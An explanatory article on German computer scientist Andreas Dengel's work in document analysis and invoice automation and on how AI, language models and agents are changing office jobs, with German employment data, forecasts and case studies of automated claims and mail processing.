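# Andreas Dengel on how AI will change knowledge work and office jobs

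## Who is Andreas Dengel, and how does his research bear on office work?

Andreas Dengel is a German computer scientist who heads the Kaiserslautern site of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). His field is document analysis, which turns scanned or digital pages into structured data. For example, a program can extract the sender, date and amount due from a letter and put each in its own database field. Dengel has worked since the 1980s on programs that do this with office mail, and German media now quote him on how AI will affect office jobs.

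According to his DFKI profile, *Prof. Dr. Prof. h.c. Andreas Dengel*, he took his doctorate in Stuttgart in 1989, ran DFKI's "Office Automation" department in 1992 and 1993, and has been a professor in Kaiserslautern since 1993. In 2019 a jury working for the federal research ministry named him one of the most influential scientists in 50 years of German AI for his work on document analysis. The state government of Rhineland-Palatinate made him its AI ambassador in September 2020. His expertise is in how machines process paperwork rather than in labour economics, though he took economics as a minor subject.

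From 1998 to 2001, Dengel was also managing partner of two successive companies under the name Insiders, the second of which became Insiders Technologies. Insiders began as a DFKI spin-off and sells software that recognises incoming documents, sorts them, extracts their data and passes it to a company's other systems. Proalpha (2025), a business software maker that announced its purchase of Insiders in September 2025, says Insiders has more than 6,000 customers, including the insurer Debeka. Dengel's profile lists no post at Insiders after 2001, but his research connection with the company continued. *Seizing the Treasure*, which he wrote with Schulz, Ebbecke and colleagues (2009), analyses what Insiders' main product had learned about invoice layouts over several years of operation.

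DFKI is a non-profit public-private partnership. The German parliament's lobby register entry, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (Bundestag, 2026), ranks public grants first and commercial activity second among DFKI's main sources of money for 2025. In an earlier version of the entry (Bundestag, 2026), DFKI states that it has no institutional base funding and that its existence depends on winning projects. Automated paperwork is still among those projects. In *AI for Society* (2025), DFKI announced a joint laboratory with the consultancy PwC Germany to work on subjects including automated document processing for public authorities.

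Dengel's institute and his former company both gain when offices automate. These ties have given him decades of contact with real invoices and the firms that pay them, which few commentators on AI and work have had. But they also influence his work. *Results of a Study on Invoice-Reading Systems in Germany* (Klein, Agne and Dengel, 2004) compared the products on the market and called the one from Insiders "the most technologically complete". The same paper noted that Insiders was a DFKI spin-out. Dengel had left Insiders' management about two years before the product demonstrations.

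### Knowledge work, tasks and jobs

Knowledge work is paid work that consists mainly of finding, judging, producing and passing on information. Some of it, such as copying an invoice amount into a ledger, is routine, meaning that it follows rules someone can state in advance. A task is a single activity and a job is the set of tasks one person does, so software can take over a task while the job remains.

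An accounts clerk's job shows why the distinction matters. The clerk types in invoice data, but also phones a supplier about a missing delivery note, chases a colleague for approval and decides what to do when the price is wrong. In telephone interviews with 70 German companies, Klein and colleagues found that an employee processed 126 invoices a day on average, or one every four minutes or so in an eight-hour day. Yet an invoice took 6.5 days from receipt to clearance. The clerk's own handling took up very little of that time, and 97% of the companies involved specialist departments in approving invoices. Software that only speeds up the typing leaves most of the delay, and Klein and colleagues advised companies to put redesigning the whole process first. They expected the software to free invoice staff for work that draws on human "cognition and creativity".

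Copying an amount is routine once the clerk has found it. Finding it on a page from a new supplier is easy for a person but surprisingly hard to write down as rules, which is why document analysis exists.

### How software handles incoming mail

Dengel's group worked out much of the sequence in the early 1990s, in a project on printed business letters. *Document Highlighting*, a 1993 DFKI report by Hoch and Dengel, shows it as a staircase that starts with an image of black and white dots and adds information at every step.

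The first step is capture. A scanner turns paper into an image, while e-mails, faxes and PDF files enter directly. The software removes specks, rotates pages that lie the wrong way and straightens crooked ones. Text recognition then converts shapes into characters, and layout analysis divides the page into blocks such as sender, date, subject and body. In the DFKI project, the program analysed the layout first and labelled the blocks from their geometry alone. The labels helped with text recognition because the program could check a half-legible word against a dictionary suited to its block.

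Classification determines what kind of document has arrived and therefore which business process it should start. Hoch and Dengel's program, INFOCLAS, distinguished orders, offers, inquiries, confirmations and advertisements. It reduced each word to its stem, removed words such as articles and prepositions, and weighted the rest. A word's weight rose with the number of times it occurred in the letter and fell with the number of letters in the collection that contained it, so a stock phrase found in every letter counted for little. INFOCLAS then matched the weighted words against lists of typical words for each type and ranked the types. For a letter that enclosed a draft contract for signature, it ranked "confirmation" first at 42% and "offer" second at 20%.

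INFOCLAS ranked the correct letter type first for 51 of the 61 letters used to build it and for 9 of 12 new ones. For two of the three new letters it got wrong, it ranked the correct type second. These results are respectable for 1993, but one more mistake among the twelve would have lowered accuracy by eight percentage points, and Hoch and Dengel themselves wanted a larger test. The 61 letters were also fairly simple, since they were all in German, ran to one or two pages, and had no tables in the text.

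The group soon built a fuller system, *OfficeMAID*, named for "mail analysis, interpretation and delivery" (Dengel, Bleisinger and colleagues, 1995). The motive, Dengel (1997) explained in *Bridging the Media Gap*, was that senders usually decide who gets a message, and given the flood of information, recipients should have a say in what reaches them. The prototype processed a purchasing department's mail, and *Message Extraction from Printed Documents* (Baumann, Ben Hadj Ali and colleagues, 1997) describes how it used prior knowledge of the department's workflows to guide its search. A department that has ordered forty chairs can expect a confirmation and then an invoice for forty chairs, which narrows what the program has to look for.

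After classification, the software extracts the fields. It can look for an invoice date by position (the template method) or by appearance (the freeform method). Klein and colleagues compared the template method to touch-typing and the freeform method to hunting for each key by its label. Templates are fast, but if a supplier redesigns its invoice, the program may pick up the wrong number without detecting the error. Klein and colleagues judged the freeform method generally better for invoices, and had heard of large customers who broke off a sales demonstration as soon as the software vendor mentioned templates.

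The program next checks the invoice against company data, which helps a great deal. Most larger firms keep orders, deliveries and payments in one software system. With a live connection to it, the invoice program can fetch the list of all known suppliers with their tax and bank account numbers, and then the goods that a given supplier has delivered and not yet been paid for. It then only has to pick the best match from a short list instead of reading an unknown string. Software vendors told Klein and colleagues that, with such a connection, their recognition rates were in the high 90 percents in most settings. The program can also check the arithmetic. The product documentation of the software company ABBYY, for instance, includes rules that quantity times unit price must equal the net price minus discount, and that net price times tax rate must equal the tax.

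Insiders' product smartFIX combines all these steps. Deckert and Gillmann, both of Insiders, explain in *smartFIX* that in the last step the program exports values it has recognised accurately and unambiguously, and sends uncertain ones to a "verification workplace", where a person checks them by hand. The corrections then serve as training material from which smartFIX derives new rules, for example where a field sits relative to a keyword. The clerk's task thus changes from typing to checking, which enables the software to refer fewer cases later on.

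Straight-through processing is the trade term for handling a case from receipt to completion without human action. In German it is called *Dunkelverarbeitung*, literally "dark processing".

### The confidence threshold

How much the software processes automatically depends heavily on its confidence threshold. It scores each reading for how likely it is to be right, and accepts readings that score above the threshold without a person checking them.

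In a hypothetical example, a company receives 1,000 invoices and a clerk spends three minutes on each, slightly less than the average that Klein and colleagues reported.

| | By hand | Lower threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices the software accepts | 0 | 800 | 600 |
| Error rate among them | – | 1% | 0.2% |
| Undetected errors among them | – | 8 | about 1 |
| Invoices left for staff | 1,000 | 200 | 400 |
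| Staff time | 50 hours | 10 hours | 20 hours |

The stricter setting takes ten extra hours of work and prevents about seven errors, or roughly an hour and a half per error. It is worthwhile if a wrong payment takes longer than that to correct, but not if the errors are trivial. The company saves most of the 50 hours with either setting, but the stricter one leaves twice as much manual work. Forecasts of how much office work software will absorb therefore depend partly on how many mistakes firms will tolerate.

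The table assumes that the clerks make no mistakes. Because people do make mistakes, sending them more cases does not automatically make the result more accurate. The companies that Klein and colleagues interviewed guessed that 5% of their invoice data contained typing or reading errors, with guesses ranging from 0 to 20%. At 5%, the clerks would add 10 errors under the lower threshold and 20 under the stricter one, bringing the totals to 18 and 21. The two settings break even at a human error rate of 3.4%. This comparison is rough, since the 5% was a guess and correcting a pre-filled screen differs from typing from paper.

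Companies make this kind of calculation with their own documents. *smartFIX statistics* (Seidler, Ebbecke and Gillmann, 2010) describes a tool that Insiders' customers used daily to tune the system for economic efficiency. It also matters where a mistake starts, because an early one can spoil every later step. *On Benchmarking of Invoice Analysis System* (Klein, Agne and Dengel, 2006) organises the testing of such systems by processing level, from dividing up the page through text recognition and classification to extraction.

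Real rates of straight-through processing can fall well short of the example's 80%. The software vendor FIS chose to advertise the case of a Bavarian hospital group that received about 52,000 invoices in 2011. About 46% belonged to the category that the purchasing module of the group's SAP software handles, and the system posted 58% of those in the background. That is about 13,900 invoices, or 27% of the total if the system posted none of the others automatically.

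### What language models and agents have changed

The steps for processing documents hardly changed for a long time. *Mit KI-basierter Textanalyse den Posteingang automatisieren* (Dukino and Kintz, 2021) describes how a service company handled paper mail in 2019. The company scanned the pages and recognized the text, classified the documents automatically, made corrections by hand, extracted data and archived the results. It stored the pages at 200 dots per inch, the resolution Hoch and Dengel had started from in 1993, and deleted all the other data.

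Language models have changed the middle steps most. They build on the transformer, a type of neural network that takes the context of each word into account. In *Automated invoice processing*, Krieger, Drews and Funk (2023) found that a transformer lost less accuracy on unfamiliar invoice layouts than older methods did. This matters because companies have little reason to maintain a template for a supplier that sends one invoice a year. In the interviews that Klein and colleagues reported, companies with more than 2,000 suppliers regarded only a fifth of them as active.

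The vendor xSuite claims in an undated fact sheet that language models raise the average recognition rate from 85% to a "realistic" 95%. Both rates are the seller's own figures. If they apply to single fields, an invoice has ten fields, and errors are independent, the share of invoices with no errors rises from about 20% to about 60%. This share matters because a clerk has to open an invoice if any field is wrong.

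Some of the old work is disappearing because of electronic invoicing, which has little to do with AI. Invoices in the ZUGFeRD and XRechnung formats contain structured data that software can import directly, without text recognition, according to the trade site SAP B1 Blog. An invoice that doesn't match its order still goes to review.

AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out a series of steps towards a set goal, take the process further than before. Oletzky and Delbrück (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Versicherung*, describe the development from straight-through processing to agents in insurance. They write that language models can already extract and check information from unstructured mail, which could make much manual data entry obsolete. An agent then requests missing documents, checks whether the policy covers the damage and works out the payment. The insurer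 Zurich uses a group of agents that does most of this for claims, including reading photos and handwriting, under a claims handler's supervision. In 2025 Oletzky and Delbrück knew of relatively few agents in regular operation at insurers, and most of the AI applications insurers had built were still pilots. Delbrück works for an insurance software company, so they had no obvious motive to understate adoption. Proalpha, announcing the Insiders purchase the same year, named agents as the next step in its development.

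This extends to clerical tasks that were never routine. It also makes the threshold harder to set. A misread amount usually shows up as a wrong total or a mismatch with the order, but there are no figures for checking whether a policy covers a burst pipe.

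## What has Dengel said about office jobs and the people who do them?

Dengel says that AI is already changing knowledge work "radically" and that people should keep making the decisions. The statements described here include no forecast for clerks, accountants or any other occupation. Most are about medicine, research or public administration, and only an opinion piece from the second half of 2026 discusses knowledge work directly.

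### Statements from 2021 to 2026

The German news service Table.Media published its profile *Andreas Dengel* (2021) in October 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared, under the headline "do not overestimate artificial intelligence". The profile opens in 1985, when Dengel began a dissertation on document analysis for Siemens. The headline is an editor's summary of his attitude, not a quotation, and doesn't include a reason for the warning.

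Four years later, he gave a joint interview with Antonio Krüger, DFKI's chief executive, in the institute's magazine (*KI als Transformator*, November 2025). Asked where AI has its greatest power to transform the economy and society, Dengel replied, "Real innovation only arises when you know the real problems." He said researchers have to understand a problem in the setting where it occurs, which is why DFKI needs close contact with users. The invoice study he co-wrote in 2004 is a good example, since its interviews with companies showed that typing accounted for little of the delay. Krüger compared AI with electricity, the wheel and the steam engine, but neither man made a forecast about jobs.

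Dengel's example of a benefit of AI was finding new uses for approved drugs. Language software extracts information from unstructured texts, machine learning finds hidden patterns in clinical and molecular data, and simulations test how a drug interacts with a protein. Much of this is knowledge work. He presented it as a gain for society and did not discuss the people who would otherwise do the reading. He did say that DFKI helps train skilled workers in AI.

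Elsewhere in the same issue, he said that a medical AI system must be able to explain why it recommends a treatment and what side effects to expect, and that it has real value only if doctors can follow its decisions. This was a recommendation about medicine, not offices.

Dengel came closest to discussing ordinary office work when DFKI signed a three-year cooperation agreement with Rhineland-Palatinate's digitalisation ministry. In DFKI's undated announcement, he said that one goal was to design new AI software and "demonstrate the performance and benefits" of such technologies in the state administration. The partners also want to document what they learn so that others can reproduce it. He didn't say which tasks the software would take over from civil servants, or whether the state would need fewer employees.

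In mid-2026 he commented on a program that outlines cells in microscope images. He said in DFKI's *Wie KI sich in der Welt orientiert* that general-purpose image models can be productive in highly specialised sciences, provided that researchers adapt them consistently to the field. His group was preparing a spin-off company to analyse cell cultures. The accompanying article, which is unsigned, describes a slow routine becoming a cooperative workflow in which the researcher clicks on a cell, the program draws its outline and the researcher corrects it. Although the words aren't Dengel's, they would also summarise AI in office work well.

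The opinion piece was a reply to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said on a podcast on 25 July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (quoted in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?*, 2026). The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself so fast that people can no longer keep track. In *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*, Dengel calls it a long-term possibility and describes the present as "more akin to an economic upheaval". The piece is undated, but it refers to European rules in force since August 2026.

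### Which tasks, and which jobs?

Dengel says AI is already changing software writing, research support, data analysis and drug development. He adds that in many tasks AI "is faster and more productive than humans". He gives no figures for either claim.

Dengel began his career with document analysis, but his list doesn't include filing, typing or invoice checking. None of the four tasks on it is routine in the sense used here, because nobody can state in advance the rules for writing a new program or choosing a promising drug. So his description doesn't support the common reassurance that AI will take the dull work and leave the interesting work to people.

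He also says AI still lacks continuous learning, a robust understanding of the world, causal thinking and the lasting integration of experience. An accounts clerk uses all of these when she remembers that a certain supplier always bills twice in December, works out why, and looks for the duplicate the following year. But if she keeps her job only because AI lacks these abilities, it will last only until engineers close the gaps, and Dengel does not say when that might happen.

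Dengel is much less specific about which jobs will change or disappear. His phrase "economic upheaval" suggests that some people will lose out, but he doesn't say who. We can't infer this from his argument against the singularity either. Even if he is entirely right about Altman, an office could lose half its staff, because software can process insurance claims without being able to design its own successor.

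### What he leaves to people

Dengel calls humans the "innovation engine". In his account, people build better AI systems, which then help people build the next generation, and he thinks an AI that does this independently is still far off. This description covers a fairly small group of workers, because few office jobs consist of inventing things.

Dengel writes that AI systems can discuss ethics, name risks and summarise moral arguments, but do not experience the consequences of what they do. They "bear no responsibility, feel no empathy" and rely on statistical patterns and goals that someone else has set. An AI agent built for efficiency can therefore make decisions that are excellent individually but harmful together. For instance, a purchasing agent that always picks the cheapest bid might save money on every order but leave the company dependent on one fragile supplier.

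Efficiency, legal compliance, fairness and sustainability are conflicting goals, and Dengel regards the choice between them as a social and political decision rather than a technical one. He thinks it should involve people who see things differently. Companies notice opportunities, researchers notice uncertainties and legal experts notice risks. Their disagreements slow decisions down but protect against collective mistakes. He thinks emotions also help because they condense experience: fear draws attention to risks, empathy protects the vulnerable and trust makes cooperation possible.

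He therefore suggests that AI could "perhaps" present different perspectives, show where goals conflict, quantify uncertainty and simulate consequences, instead of delivering one optimal answer. The decision would remain with "humans or democratically legitimised institutions".

This argument doesn't depend on people being more intelligent than machines. Dengel writes that AI already is, or soon will be, more intelligent than humans in many respects, depending on the perspective. Better software would therefore not refute his argument, which makes it stronger than one based on what AI can't do.

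A weak point in this argument is that many office workers do not experience the consequences of their decisions either. A claims handler who turns down a payment for a burst pipe rarely sees the flooded kitchen. But the handler's name is on the file, and a manager can ask questions. This kind of responsibility depends more on how a company is organised than on feelings.

Dengel's proposed remedies also deserve some caution, because he recommends a technique that his own institute, DFKI, develops. He writes that AI will need a combination of techniques, including knowledge graphs, which are databases of explicitly linked facts. DFKI says its Kaiserslautern team has built large knowledge graphs with a spin-off company, intelligentX. Dengel may well be right about the technique, but he himself discounts Altman's remark partly because Altman is a businessman with a stock market listing ahead.

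### Does it follow that jobs remain?

In the statements above, Dengel does not make the popular argument that jobs will remain because they involve more than the routine tasks AI takes over, but others in Germany come close to it. IBE Ludwigshafen (2025), an employment research institute, finds that automation mainly displaces routine activities and that occupations change rather than simply vanish. In TU Dortmund's *What jobs can be replaced by AI?*, Cornelius Schubert expects a new division of labour between people and machines in most cases, and full replacement only rarely.

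Both claims can be true while many people lose their jobs, because an occupation can survive with far fewer people in it. Suppose ten clerks spend 60% of their time entering data and 40% on queries and disputes. Software takes over the data entry, but checking its output requires 10% of the clerks' former working time. The number of clerks the company needs is then:

current staff × (1 − share automated + share spent checking) × change in workload

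If the workload stays the same, the company needs 10 × (1 − 0.6 + 0.1) × 1 = 5 clerks. The occupation still exists, and those five probably have more interesting work than before. All ten could stay only if the workload doubled or the company found them new tasks.

The argument that jobs will remain after routine tasks disappear therefore needs at least three further premises. Demand for the work, or for new work, has to grow enough to fill the time saved. Software has to remain unable to do the other tasks, which Dengel's own list of changing work makes doubtful. And the people who did the routine tasks have to be able to do the others, but a clerk hired for fast and accurate typing may not be good at settling disputes with suppliers.

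However, IBE Ludwigshafen points out that people still do some work that could in theory be automated. A company that receives few invoices may never recover the cost of the software, in which case the share automated in the formula is close to zero. The formula also leaves out what a company does with its savings, which it might use to cut prices, win customers and hire.

Dengel's argument from responsibility needs extra premises to show that many jobs will survive. When software accepts an invoice unchecked, the company is still liable for a wrong payment, and a person still chose the confidence threshold. But that one choice can cover thousands of invoices, so people can remain responsible while doing very little work. To preserve many jobs, a law or company rule would have to require a person to examine each case properly, and the examination would have to take time.

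His condition for medical AI, that doctors must understand the reasons for every recommendation, is nearly such a rule, because it requires some of a doctor's time for every patient. If insurers applied the same standard to rejected claims, they would have to keep a good number of claims handlers. His proposal for AI that sets out options works in the opposite direction. Many analysts and policy officers are paid to gather viewpoints, estimate uncertainty and model consequences, so even an AI that leaves every decision to people could take over much of the preparation.

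### Before and after ChatGPT

Dengel seems to have remained cautious about AI after ChatGPT arrived in late 2022. The 2021 headline was a warning against overestimating the technology, and in his 2026 piece he warns against hype about the singularity.

However, he now expects software to affect a wider range of work. The 2004 invoice study left "cognition and creativity" to people. By 2026 he was describing AI that analyses data and supports research, which looks like cognition, and the role he reserved for people had shifted towards innovation, responsibility and choosing goals. Software changed enormously between those dates, so he may not have changed his mind. A headline and a sentence in a jointly written paper are also too little evidence to establish what he thought about office jobs before ChatGPT.

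## How do his statements compare with what has happened?

Dengel's claim that AI is changing knowledge work "radically" matches the abilities of the best AI systems more closely than it matches how most offices have used them so far. German employment figures up to 2025 show no general slump in the occupations that AI affects most, though people in their twenties have fared worse than their older colleagues.

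### How far have companies automated office work?

The share of German companies using AI rose from 20% to 36% in a year, according to *Beyond the Pilot* (March 2026), a report on insurance by Bitkom, the German digital industry's association. A company may count as using AI even if only a few employees draft e-mails with a chatbot. Bitkom writes that many insurers have completed successful pilots and that the main difficulty is connecting the AI to existing systems and extending it across the company. Project experience suggests that about half of the effort goes into managing change among the staff, and the other half into data preparation, model training and integration.

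One of Bitkom's cases involves reading incoming letters, the task Dengel's group began with. At the insurance broker MRH Trowe, employees used to spend about 45 seconds per letter searching the customer database for the right client and contract, and a letter often took more than three days to reach the person responsible. Now text recognition and a language model extract the contract number, client and document type, and the letter is in the database after about three minutes, at a cost of 14 US cents. The system recognises about 95% of the information correctly, and about half of the documents go through without human action. The main obstacle to a higher share is that the broker's database lacks many contract numbers, a problem that a better language model would not do much to solve.

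The insurer DOMCURA has gone further. Since 2024 it has used a system built on ChatGPT models that asks customers for missing documents, checks photos and invoices, and opens the claim file. For claims of up to €3,500, the system now also checks whether the policy covers the damage and settles the claim automatically. If the documents are complete, this takes ten minutes instead of the six to eight weeks claims used to take. Nobody lost a job, but DOMCURA abolished 12 vacant posts in a claims department of 43. It says it could not have filled them anyway.

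These cases show what is possible, but they may not be typical. The descriptions come from the companies that built or bought the systems, and few companies mention failures in their promotional material.

*Neue AI@Work Umfrageergebnisse zeigen* (ifaa, 23 November 2026) reports on a broader online survey of 2,632 participants from across the EU. ifaa, a German institute for applied work science, ran the survey for the European Employers' Institute. All participants came from companies that already use AI, and each described the one application that had benefited their company most. Even so, only 36% reported shorter processing times and 33% higher labour productivity. The most common benefit, reported by 40%, was better communication with customers.

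ifaa also reports that AI reduced the pressure of work on employees in 43% of cases and let them concentrate more on valuable tasks in 37%. These answers describe employees' workload from the company's point of view. An accounts clerk might describe the same change differently.

The survey's results look modest next to Dengel's statement that in many tasks AI "is faster and more productive than humans", but both can be true because he was writing about tasks and the survey was about results for the company. A program may read an invoice in a second while the invoice still waits days for a manager's approval, as Dengel and his co-authors found in 2004.

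The evidence on tasks has moved strongly in his favour. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent managed 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

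"Many tasks" is therefore a fair description, but "most" would be an overstatement, since even the best agent fell short of the professional on nearly three projects in five. The index also measures quality, so it doesn't test whether Dengel was right to say "faster". A freelance project is easier to hand over than a clerk's job because it comes with a brief and ends with a finished product, whereas a clerk has to know which colleague approves which invoice and why a supplier is angry.

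### Has office employment fallen?

The most direct German evidence comes from the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), the research body of the Federal Employment Agency. The IAB's *KI bisher kein Jobkiller, aber Berufseinsteiger zunehmend betroffen* (2026), published on 13 October, compares the growth of full-time employment since 2022 in occupations that AI affects strongly with growth in occupations that it affects less. The results differ sharply by age.

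| Age group | Employment growth in strongly affected occupations, compared with less affected ones |
|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.2 percentage points lower |
| 30–39 | almost 6 percentage points higher |
| 40–64 | about 5 percentage points higher |

Overall, the strongly affected occupations did better than the others. The negative link for people in their twenties is not statistically significant, so chance could explain it, but it has strengthened over time. The weak economy mattered more, and in occupations in struggling sectors, employment of young people fell by 4.2% between 2022 and 2025. Oliver Schlenker, one of the IAB researchers, thinks AI has probably played a fairly minor part.

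The higher figures for older employees do not prove that AI creates jobs. Some of the affected occupations may have been growing anyway. Employees also move from the first row of the table to the second when they turn 30, so heavy recruitment of young people before 2022 could raise the older group's numbers years later, even if hiring has since stopped.

A second institute, ifo, sees the same pattern and describes it in stronger terms. Its *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026), published on 9 November, compares employment and hiring by age in 140 occupations. Employment of young entrants is falling in the occupations most exposed to AI, while total employment is stable. Clemens Fuest, ifo's president, said there was no sign yet of broad job cuts, but that people starting their careers were feeling the change first. Ifo may use stronger terms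 because its indicator includes hiring. When a company stops recruiting beginners, its hiring figures change at once, but its total number of young employees changes only gradually.

By February 2026, according to heise online's *Federal Government*, the German government had told the Green Party's parliamentary group that there was no empirical evidence of AI systematically making it harder to start a career. Analyses from the United States already pointed to a marked decline among young adults in occupations exposed to AI, but IAB studies had found no comparable decline in Germany.

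The pattern fits decisions like DOMCURA's. When a company abolishes vacant posts, its current staff keep their jobs, but job seekers have fewer openings.

#### Forecasts for the next 15 years

In November 2026, Andrea Nahles, the head of the Federal Employment Agency, told the newspaper *Handelsblatt* that AI would eliminate about 800,000 German jobs within 15 years and create a similar number of new ones. Rhein-Zeitung's *Nahles* (2026) reported the losses in its headline and the new jobs in the line below. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Almanya’da yapay zekanın 15 yılda 800 bin işi değiştirmesi bekleniyor*, she expects business service providers and analytical jobs in banks and insurance companies to be worst affected.

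Her figures match an earlier scenario from her agency's research institute, so they are probably not independent evidence. Zika, Hassemer and colleagues (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, compared a German economy that adopts AI widely with a reference scenario that continues existing trends. After 15 years, the total number of jobs was about the same in both, but AI had created or eliminated 1.6 million jobs over that period. Zika and colleagues also cite a general projection up to 2040 that gives a sense of scale.

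| Forecast | Jobs lost | New jobs | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General projection, 2023 to 2040 | 4.0 million | 3.1 million | –0.9 million |
| AI scenario, over 15 years | 1.6 million lost or created in total | | about zero |
| Nahles, over 15 years | about 800,000 | a similar number | about zero |

In the general projection, the net decline is mainly due to an ageing population. The projected gross loss is five times the figure Nahles gave for AI. The AI scenario's net result is measured against the reference scenario, so "about zero" means AI makes little difference to the total, which may still shrink.

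The net change of zero also depends on assumptions. In the scenario, companies first need more workers to build data centres and prepare data. Later they need slightly fewer as efficiency rises, and new business models make up the difference towards the end of the period. If these businesses arrive late or employ few people, the losses remain. Even if they arrive on time, the new jobs will often be in other industries. The scenario has 110,000 more people working in IT and information services and 120,000 fewer in business services, and a bookkeeper can't simply move from one to the other. Zika and colleagues left the effect on individual occupations to a later study, so their scenario has no forecast for clerks.

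The government sounds more hopeful. On 3 November, a week before Nahles's figures became widely known, *Regierung und BA sehen Job-Chancen durch KI* (2026) reported that the government and the Federal Employment Agency rejected warnings of mass job losses and expected the opposite. That could mean a net gain in jobs, which would go beyond Nahles's figures, which balance out, or only that mass unemployment won't happen, which would be consistent with them.

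Dengel's phrase "economic upheaval" fits the gross figures much better than the net one, because the number of jobs can end up the same even when hundreds of thousands of people have had to change jobs.

### Does AI stop at routine tasks?

Critics have disputed for years that AI takes only routine work. The sociologist Böhle (2021) argues in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* that the distinction between routine and demanding work dates from Taylorism, when factories split labour into small standardised steps, and is no longer a good guide to what machines can do. Computers mastered chess, a demanding game, long ago. Collecting bins and putting them back looks simple, but Böhle considers it harder to automate than a complicated billing procedure. In his view, AI does well where well-structured data describe the work and badly where the information is diffuse. On this view, accounting, insurance and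 administration are more exposed to automation than refuse collection.

Böhle published this before ChatGPT, and part of his dividing line has since moved, though his point about physical work has held up better. The software at MRH Trowe handles half of the letters on its own, even though they vary so much that its developers could assume little beyond the usual positions of the sender and recipient.

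Official figures on what technology could do are consistent with this. Zika and colleagues report that in 2022, 38% of German employees covered by social insurance worked in occupations where technology could perform at least 70% of the tasks, up from 34% in 2019. The automatable share is still highest in less skilled occupations, but it rose fastest in expert ones. In their 15-year scenario, the largest long-term reduction is among experts. Dengel is on the critics' side, since his list of work that AI is already changing includes software writing and drug development.

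The best reply is that people may keep doing a task for years after software could do it. Zika and colleagues point out that the change has to be legal and profitable, and that fitting AI into existing work takes time and money. In earlier data, employment in highly automatable occupations tended to grow more slowly but did not fall, and in some it grew strongly. In IAB's new results for people in their twenties, AI is linked to falling employment in manufacturing and in occupations that don't usually require a degree, even though AI affects those occupations less on average than graduate ones. This is some evidence against the expectation that graduates will suffer first.

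This reply is good evidence about the years up to 2025 but weak evidence about later years. IAB's employment figures end around when the best agent could complete 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and companies have had little time to respond to agents that complete 41.3%. Legal obstacles, costs and the difficulty of integration slow change but don't permanently limit it.

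### Do people still need to check and decide?

People still need to check AI's work, because even the best models are less reliable than their top scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged only 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

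Office decisions need to be consistent as well as accurate. An insurer that accepts a claim for a burst pipe on Monday and rejects an identical one on Tuesday has treated a customer unfairly, even if it makes few errors overall.

The exam questions were based on ones that some model had already got wrong, so ordinary office mail would probably produce fewer errors. But visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. This is a problem for software that reads crooked scans and photographs of damaged kitchens.

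Inconsistency can be useful for catching errors, because a company can run the same document through a model several times and send it to a clerk if the answers differ. This works rather like a confidence threshold. However, it misses any error that the model repeats, such as misreading a smudged digit the same way every time.

How checking affects a job depends on how the company organises the work. Böckler Impuls' *Roboter am Schreibtisch* (2024) summarises a study by Thomas Lühr and Tobias Kämpf, who conducted 76 interviews in the offices of 21 companies in the car industry, IT, banking and insurance. The Hans Böckler Foundation, which is close to the trade unions, supported the study.

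Lühr and Kämpf found that work had improved in the payroll department of a large IT company. Employees used to copy records into the system and check them by hand. After AI took over these tasks, the remaining employees analysed the data, trained the software and divided the work among themselves. A regional bank planned a similar change. Its clerks would assess customers' balance sheets instead of compiling them, and be allowed to make decisions previously left to their superiors. The bank was short of skilled workers, which gave it a reason to invest in the ones it had.

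At a medium-sized financial company, the opposite happened. Its clerks had processed payments for several banks and sorted out problems such as faulty cash machine transactions. AI now does all of this work, including ordering the payment and e-mailing the customer, while the remaining clerks watch for errors. Lühr and Kämpf compare such employees to stokers on an electric locomotive.

With 21 companies, the study can show that both outcomes occur but not how common each is. The summary refers to "remaining" employees at both the payroll department and the payments company, so better work for some people can go together with fewer jobs. ifaa's survey, from the employers' side, found mostly relief and motivation. The interviews help explain why a survey of companies might miss the stokers, because from the company's point of view their workload has fallen.

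It is also a practical problem if the people who check automated decisions lose their skills. Böhle notes that highly automated factories still need skilled people to monitor them, and that these people rely on experience as well as formal knowledge. Clerks have traditionally gained such experience by handling ordinary cases. If software handles these cases and companies recruit fewer beginners, it is unclear who will be able to recognise a wrong decision in fifteen years.

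Dengel wants people to make decisions, however accurate the software is, because they bear the responsibility. Yet some companies already let software make small decisions. At DOMCURA, it settles claims below €3,500 on its own, though staff can review and overrule any decision. The limit caps the cost of a single mistake. The insurer Markel is stricter. Its AI screens business customers in about nine seconds but may not commit the company to insuring anyone.

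In practice, people often set the limit and decide which cases deserve a second look, while software decides the rest. This is less than Dengel recommends if he means that a person should weigh up each case, but he doesn't say whether he means that.

### Which statements are too vague to test?

Several of Dengel's statements would fit almost any outcome. "Radically" has no threshold, so someone could apply it to the 36% of companies that use AI or to the employment figures that have barely moved. "Economic upheaval" is just as vague. "Faster and more productive" can be tested, but only for a specific task and system. A single long list of tasks would be enough to confirm "many tasks."

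Nahles's forecast looks much more precise, but it will be difficult to check even in 2041. Statisticians will be able to count how many Germans have jobs, but not how many would have had them without AI. The gross loss of 800,000 jobs she forecasts will also be hard to check, because companies rarely cut a post for only one reason. DOMCURA's 12 posts, for example, could count as losses to AI or to the shortage of skilled workers.

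Dengel's statement that people should keep making decisions is a recommendation, so employment data cannot refute it. But anyone with access to an insurer's files could check whether people still make the decisions there, for example by counting how many of the claims rejected last year were read by a person first.
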